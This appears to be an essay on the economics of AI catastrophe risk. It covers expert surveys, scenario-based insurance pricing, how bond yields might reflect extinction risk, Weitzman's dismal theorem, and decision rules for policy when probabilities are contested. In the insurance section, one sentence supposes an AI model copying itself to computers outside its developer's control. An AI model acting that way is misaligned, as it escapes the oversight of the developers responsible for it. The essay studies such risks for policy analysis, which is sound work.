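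Experts have also estimated the nearer-term risk of smaller disasters, including 272 who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged that 18 of these risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, and that five still did even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths equal a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. An insurer couldn't calculate a premium from these answers because they don't distinguish between losses of such different sizes.

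Some researchers may find it easier to say what they want governments to do than to estimate the risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of respondents to a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Such a majority is politically important, but someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both favour a slowdown.

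### Pricing disasters that have never happened

As part of the federal terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury already requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario was a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium that the wind would carry about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to work out the property damage, lost business and injury claims under their own policies.

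*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this repeatedly for AI. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. In each round, an agency writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such a disaster would happen and what it would cost. The agency then adds the result to a running total and publishes it. Each round moves one disaster out of the group that nobody has thought of.

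The expected loss per year from each kind of disaster is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. With invented numbers, the total might look like this:

| Disaster | Times per year | Average cost | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted cyberattack (has happened) | 0.2 | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Attack on a national power grid (imagined) | 0.01 | $200 billion | $2 billion |
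| Nerve agent released on a subway (imagined) | 0.005 | $40 billion | $0.2 billion |

An analyst who relied only on past events would estimate $0.4 billion a year, less than a sixth of the $2.6 billion total. One who thought casually about the future might allow for a quarter of the imagined losses and would still be $1.65 billion too low. In general, the shortfall is

(1 − π) × λ × ξ,

where π is the share of the imagined losses that the analyst allows for, λ is how often those disasters happen and ξ is their average cost.

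Detailed scenarios can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. In one that Carpenter and colleagues describe, a terrorist gains access to an AI that designs molecules, obtains a cheap recipe for a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory, and spreads it through subway cars used by 5,000 people. An underwriter can estimate how likely each stage is if the earlier ones succeed. If there were five stages, each with a 20% chance of success, the plot would have about a 1-in-3,000 chance of succeeding, probably lower than most people would guess after hearing the story. Listing the stages also helps identify where a safeguard would stop the plot.

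But too much detail makes any single scenario almost impossible. The chance of this attack on one particular February morning is tiny, so underwriters have to price the whole class of similar attacks. They must also avoid counting the same disaster twice. If two teams described essentially the same grid attack in different scenarios, adding both would raise the example's total from $2.6 billion to $4.6 billion.

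Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. This is sensible, because people who have invented a disaster may come to find it plausible. But the separation doesn't remove errors that all the underwriters share. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which can't be checked against outcomes because the disasters are imagined. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have worked through many scenarios may become too confident that they have imagined the worst.

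The Treasury's exercise is a precedent for only half of this method, because the Treasury asked insurers how much the Atlanta bomb would cost them but not how likely it was. Insurers can estimate their losses well because they know which buildings and workers they cover. The version for AI disasters that Carpenter proposed in August 2026 could therefore be very useful for deciding how much insurance to require or how large a government backstop should be, even if the probability estimates remained rough.

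The part of the work that insurers do well is irrelevant to extinction, and they have no special knowledge of its probability. They could still study the early stages that an extinction might share with a smaller disaster, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. The resulting estimate would cover only the routes to extinction that someone had thought of, and it might miss the most dangerous one.

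### Why extinction risk should raise interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be better evidence than survey answers. Suppose someone can lend $1 today and receive 1 + r dollars next year. Lending means giving up some consumption now, with a value of u′(c₀). The repayment is worth (1 + r) × u′(c₁) if the lender survives the year. If the annual chance of extinction is δ and people discount the future at a rate ρ, they will lend until

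u′(c₀) = (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ).

If consumption grows at rate g, next year's extra dollar matters less than today's, by a factor of (1 + g)^(−γ), where γ is the curvature of utility. For small numbers, the condition becomes

r = ρ + δ + γ × g.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is 3%. A 1% annual chance of extinction raises it to 4%, because people have less reason to save for a year they may not live to see. If they instead expect growth of 10%, the rate rises to 11%, because they will soon be richer and would rather borrow than save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real rates would rise whether transformative AI threatened extinction or sped up growth. They support the claim about growth with survey data from many countries, which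 show that real rates are higher where people expect faster growth.

In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They suggested that either investors were right to think transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Low rates are much better evidence against a near-certain transformation than against a modest risk of one. A bond that matures in 30 years is worth nothing to its owner if everyone has died by then. It is worth almost nothing if AI has made everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. A 10% chance of either outcome should therefore lower the bond's price by about 10%, which raises its yield only slightly when spread over 30 years:

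| Chance of extinction or an extreme boom within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 1 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move yields by a third of a percentage point, so it would be very hard to tell from the level of yields alone whether investors saw a 10% risk of extinction or none.

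Changes in yields over a few days are easier to connect to AI. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary Treasury bonds, inflation-protected Treasury bonds and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken the releases as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

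In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a fall in yields could mean that investors expected slower growth in consumption than before, or that they thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. For example, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in a 30-year yield would match a drop in the chance of an extreme outcome from 10% to about 7%. The yield can't show whether investors had become less worried about extinction or less hopeful about a boom. They may also have expected a better AI model than the one they got. With so few releases, unrelated economic news could have affected the average.

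Theories disagree even about whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can mean better goods as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar in 2040 will buy a cure for a disease that is incurable today, people have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more.

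In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy in which the households that are richest when transformative AI arrives control the largest share of its labour, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. Lenders then demand high interest rates for giving up money when it matters most. If control of AI is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Much lower rates might mean that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, or that they don't expect wealth to determine who controls it.

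Another problem is that no asset pays out after extinction. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone in ten years can borrow $100,000 at 3%, spend it now and owe $134,000 only if the prediction is wrong. But few people can borrow much without a job or a house to back the loan, and many would rather not spend their last years that way. An investment fund can bet that bond prices will fall, but it profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to collect. If they don't, the fund loses money every year until extinction.

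An investor who correctly foresees a boom can buy shares and enjoy the profits, but nobody would be left to enjoy the profits from a correct bet on extinction. Market prices are therefore likely to reflect information about AI's effect on growth much better than information about extinction. Well-informed investors could be very worried about extinction and still have no profitable trade that would move prices.

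### When the expected loss has no limit

A government could still act without a precise probability if the possible loss were so large that even a tiny chance of it justified almost any precaution. Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" about climate change describes conditions under which a society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to make the future slightly safer.

The key step is a comparison between how fast the probability of a worse disaster falls and how fast the value of an extra dollar rises. At a curvature of 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption will halve, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before:

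| Consumption that remains | Chance | Value of an extra dollar, compared with today | Chance × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 0.5% | 16 | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 0.25% | 64 | 0.16 |

The last column doubles with each row. If the table continues forever, the column's total is infinite, and so is the expected value of a guaranteed dollar in the future. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the column's entries would shrink and add up to less than 0.07. Statisticians call the first kind of distribution fat-tailed and the second thin-tailed.

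Weitzman showed that having only a few observations can produce the fat tail, because people can't be sure how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for this uncertainty makes extreme disasters more likely than they would be if the spread were known. As the disasters get worse, their probability falls too slowly to offset the rising value of an extra dollar. No one has observed an existential catastrophe from transformative AI, so the problem should be at least as serious there as it is for the climate.

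William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, among other economists, replied that an extra dollar can't become infinitely valuable, because people die before their consumption reaches zero, and that a society can't pay more than it has. Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has a limit, a fat-tailed risk doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin-tailed one.

This reply removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on where the economist sets the limit. In the table, if consumption can't fall below an eighth of today's level, a guaranteed future dollar is worth $1.26 now. If the floor is about a thousandth of today's level, it is worth $42, and if the floor is a millionth, about $42,000. Weitzman accepted that there must be some limit, which he related to the value of a statistical life, but he stressed that nobody knows what it is for a whole civilisation. The very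 cautious results of Growiec and Prettner depend on a similar choice.

The theorem is about survivors who become desperately poor, not about extinction, after which nobody could receive the guaranteed dollar. But the loss from extinction also needs a limit, and the choice of limit matters just as much. If only people now alive count, the loss is $80,000 trillion, or about 700 years of world output, and reducing the risk by one in a million is worth $80 billion. If the next thousand generations counted equally, the same reduction would be worth about $80 trillion, or roughly 70% of a year's world output. No government could raise that much for such a small reduction, so its budget would depend on what it could raise rather than on the estimated loss.

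### Several catastrophes at once

Governments also have to deal with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In 2015 Pindyck and Ian Martin showed that when catastrophes are large enough to change how rich society will be, governments can't rely on the usual advice to assess each project separately and approve every one whose benefits exceed its costs.

Suppose society would permanently give up 40% of its consumption to remove the danger from AI alone, and the same to remove the danger from pandemics alone. Each would actually cost 30%, so both projects pass the usual test. At a curvature of 2, Martin and Pindyck's rule is to choose the set of projects that makes

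(1 + the sum of w/(1 − w)) × (the product of 1 − τ)

as large as possible, where w is the share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a catastrophe and τ is the share that prevention costs. Doing neither project gives 1. Doing one gives 1.67 × 0.7, or about 1.17, which is as good as a permanent 17% rise in consumption. Doing both gives 2.33 × 0.49, or about 1.14. Society should prevent one of the catastrophes and live with the other.

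The second project is worth less because the first has already made the future richer and the present poorer. An extra dollar will therefore matter less later, and society has less to spare now. These effects are negligible for small projects, such as a road or a bridge, but not for safety budgets of 5% or 15% of GDP. Jones calculates the best budget as if AI were the only catastrophe.

Extinction risks also interact in the opposite direction, because protecting people from one cause of death is worth more if they won't soon die of another. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have an independent 50% chance of killing everyone this century. Humanity then has a 25% chance of surviving both. Removing one danger raises this by 25 points, to 50%, and removing the other as well adds another 50 points. If each risk were 1%, removing the second would add hardly more than removing the first,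 so this effect is important mainly for people who think the dangers are very high.

### Choosing between 0.1% and 10%

Suppose advisers disagree about whether releasing a new AI system carries a 0.1% or a 10% chance of catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost 1,000 units of welfare. The government can allow the release at once, which is worth 20 units, or restrict it, which is worth only 4 but removes nine tenths of the risk. Subtracting the expected loss gives:

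| Policy | Result if the risk is 0.1% | Result if the risk is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release, worth 20 units | 19 | –80 |
| Restrict, worth 4 units | 3.9 | –6 |

A government that maximises expected value has to decide how much to trust each adviser. If it trusts them equally, it should restrict the system, because release averages –30.5 and restriction averages –1.05. If it gives the higher estimate a weight of only 5%, it should allow the release, which then averages 14.1, compared with 3.4 for restriction. Restriction becomes the better choice once that weight exceeds about 17%.

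Under the worst-case rule, the government doesn't have to choose weights. It finds each policy's worst result over all the probabilities it considers reasonable, and picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. In the example, the worst result is –6 if the government restricts the system and –80 if it doesn't, so it restricts the system. Lashkari suggested this rule as an alternative to Jones's approach because people often dislike ambiguity more than a known risk.

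Another rule minimises the greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between the result a government gets and the best it could have had. Restricting a system with a 0.1% risk leads to a regret of 15.1 units, while releasing one with a 10% risk leads to a regret of 74 units, so this rule also favours restriction here. With only two policies and two estimates, the rule always gives the same answer as weighting the estimates equally.

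The rules disagree more if the technology is more valuable. If release were worth 60 units instead of 20, they would recommend:

| Rule | Release worth 20 units | Release worth 60 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value, with 5% weight on the higher estimate | Release | Release |
| Expected value, with equal weights | Restrict | Release |
| Smallest possible regret | Restrict | Release |
| Best worst case | Restrict | Restrict |

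Some economists prefer a compromise that considers both estimates but gives extra weight to the worse one. A government that put three quarters of the weight on the 10% estimate would restrict the system in both columns. This compromise doesn't settle the dispute, because someone still has to choose the extra weight.

The size of the loss can matter more than the choice of rule. If the government counted enough future generations to make the loss from the catastrophe 18 times as large, restriction would be better than a release worth 20 units even at a risk of 0.1%. All four rules would then lead to the same choice, and the advisers would no longer need to agree on the probability, though they would have to debate the value of future people.

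The worst-case rule is attractive when nobody trusts the probability estimates, but its recommendation still depends on which estimates the government takes seriously. Suppose a third adviser warns that restriction would let a careless foreign rival build the system first, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. The worst result of restriction becomes –146, and the rule now recommends release. Supporters of either speed or delay can therefore use the rule if they can describe a bad enough outcome.

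A government may also be able to learn more before it decides. If a reliable study could show which estimate was right, the government could release the system at a 0.1% risk and restrict it at 10%. With equal weights on the two estimates and a release worth 20 units, the study would raise the average result from –1.05 to 6.5. It would therefore be worth up to about 7.6 units, more than a third of the benefit of release. A government that judged every plan by its worst case would place no value on the study, because the worst result would still be –6.
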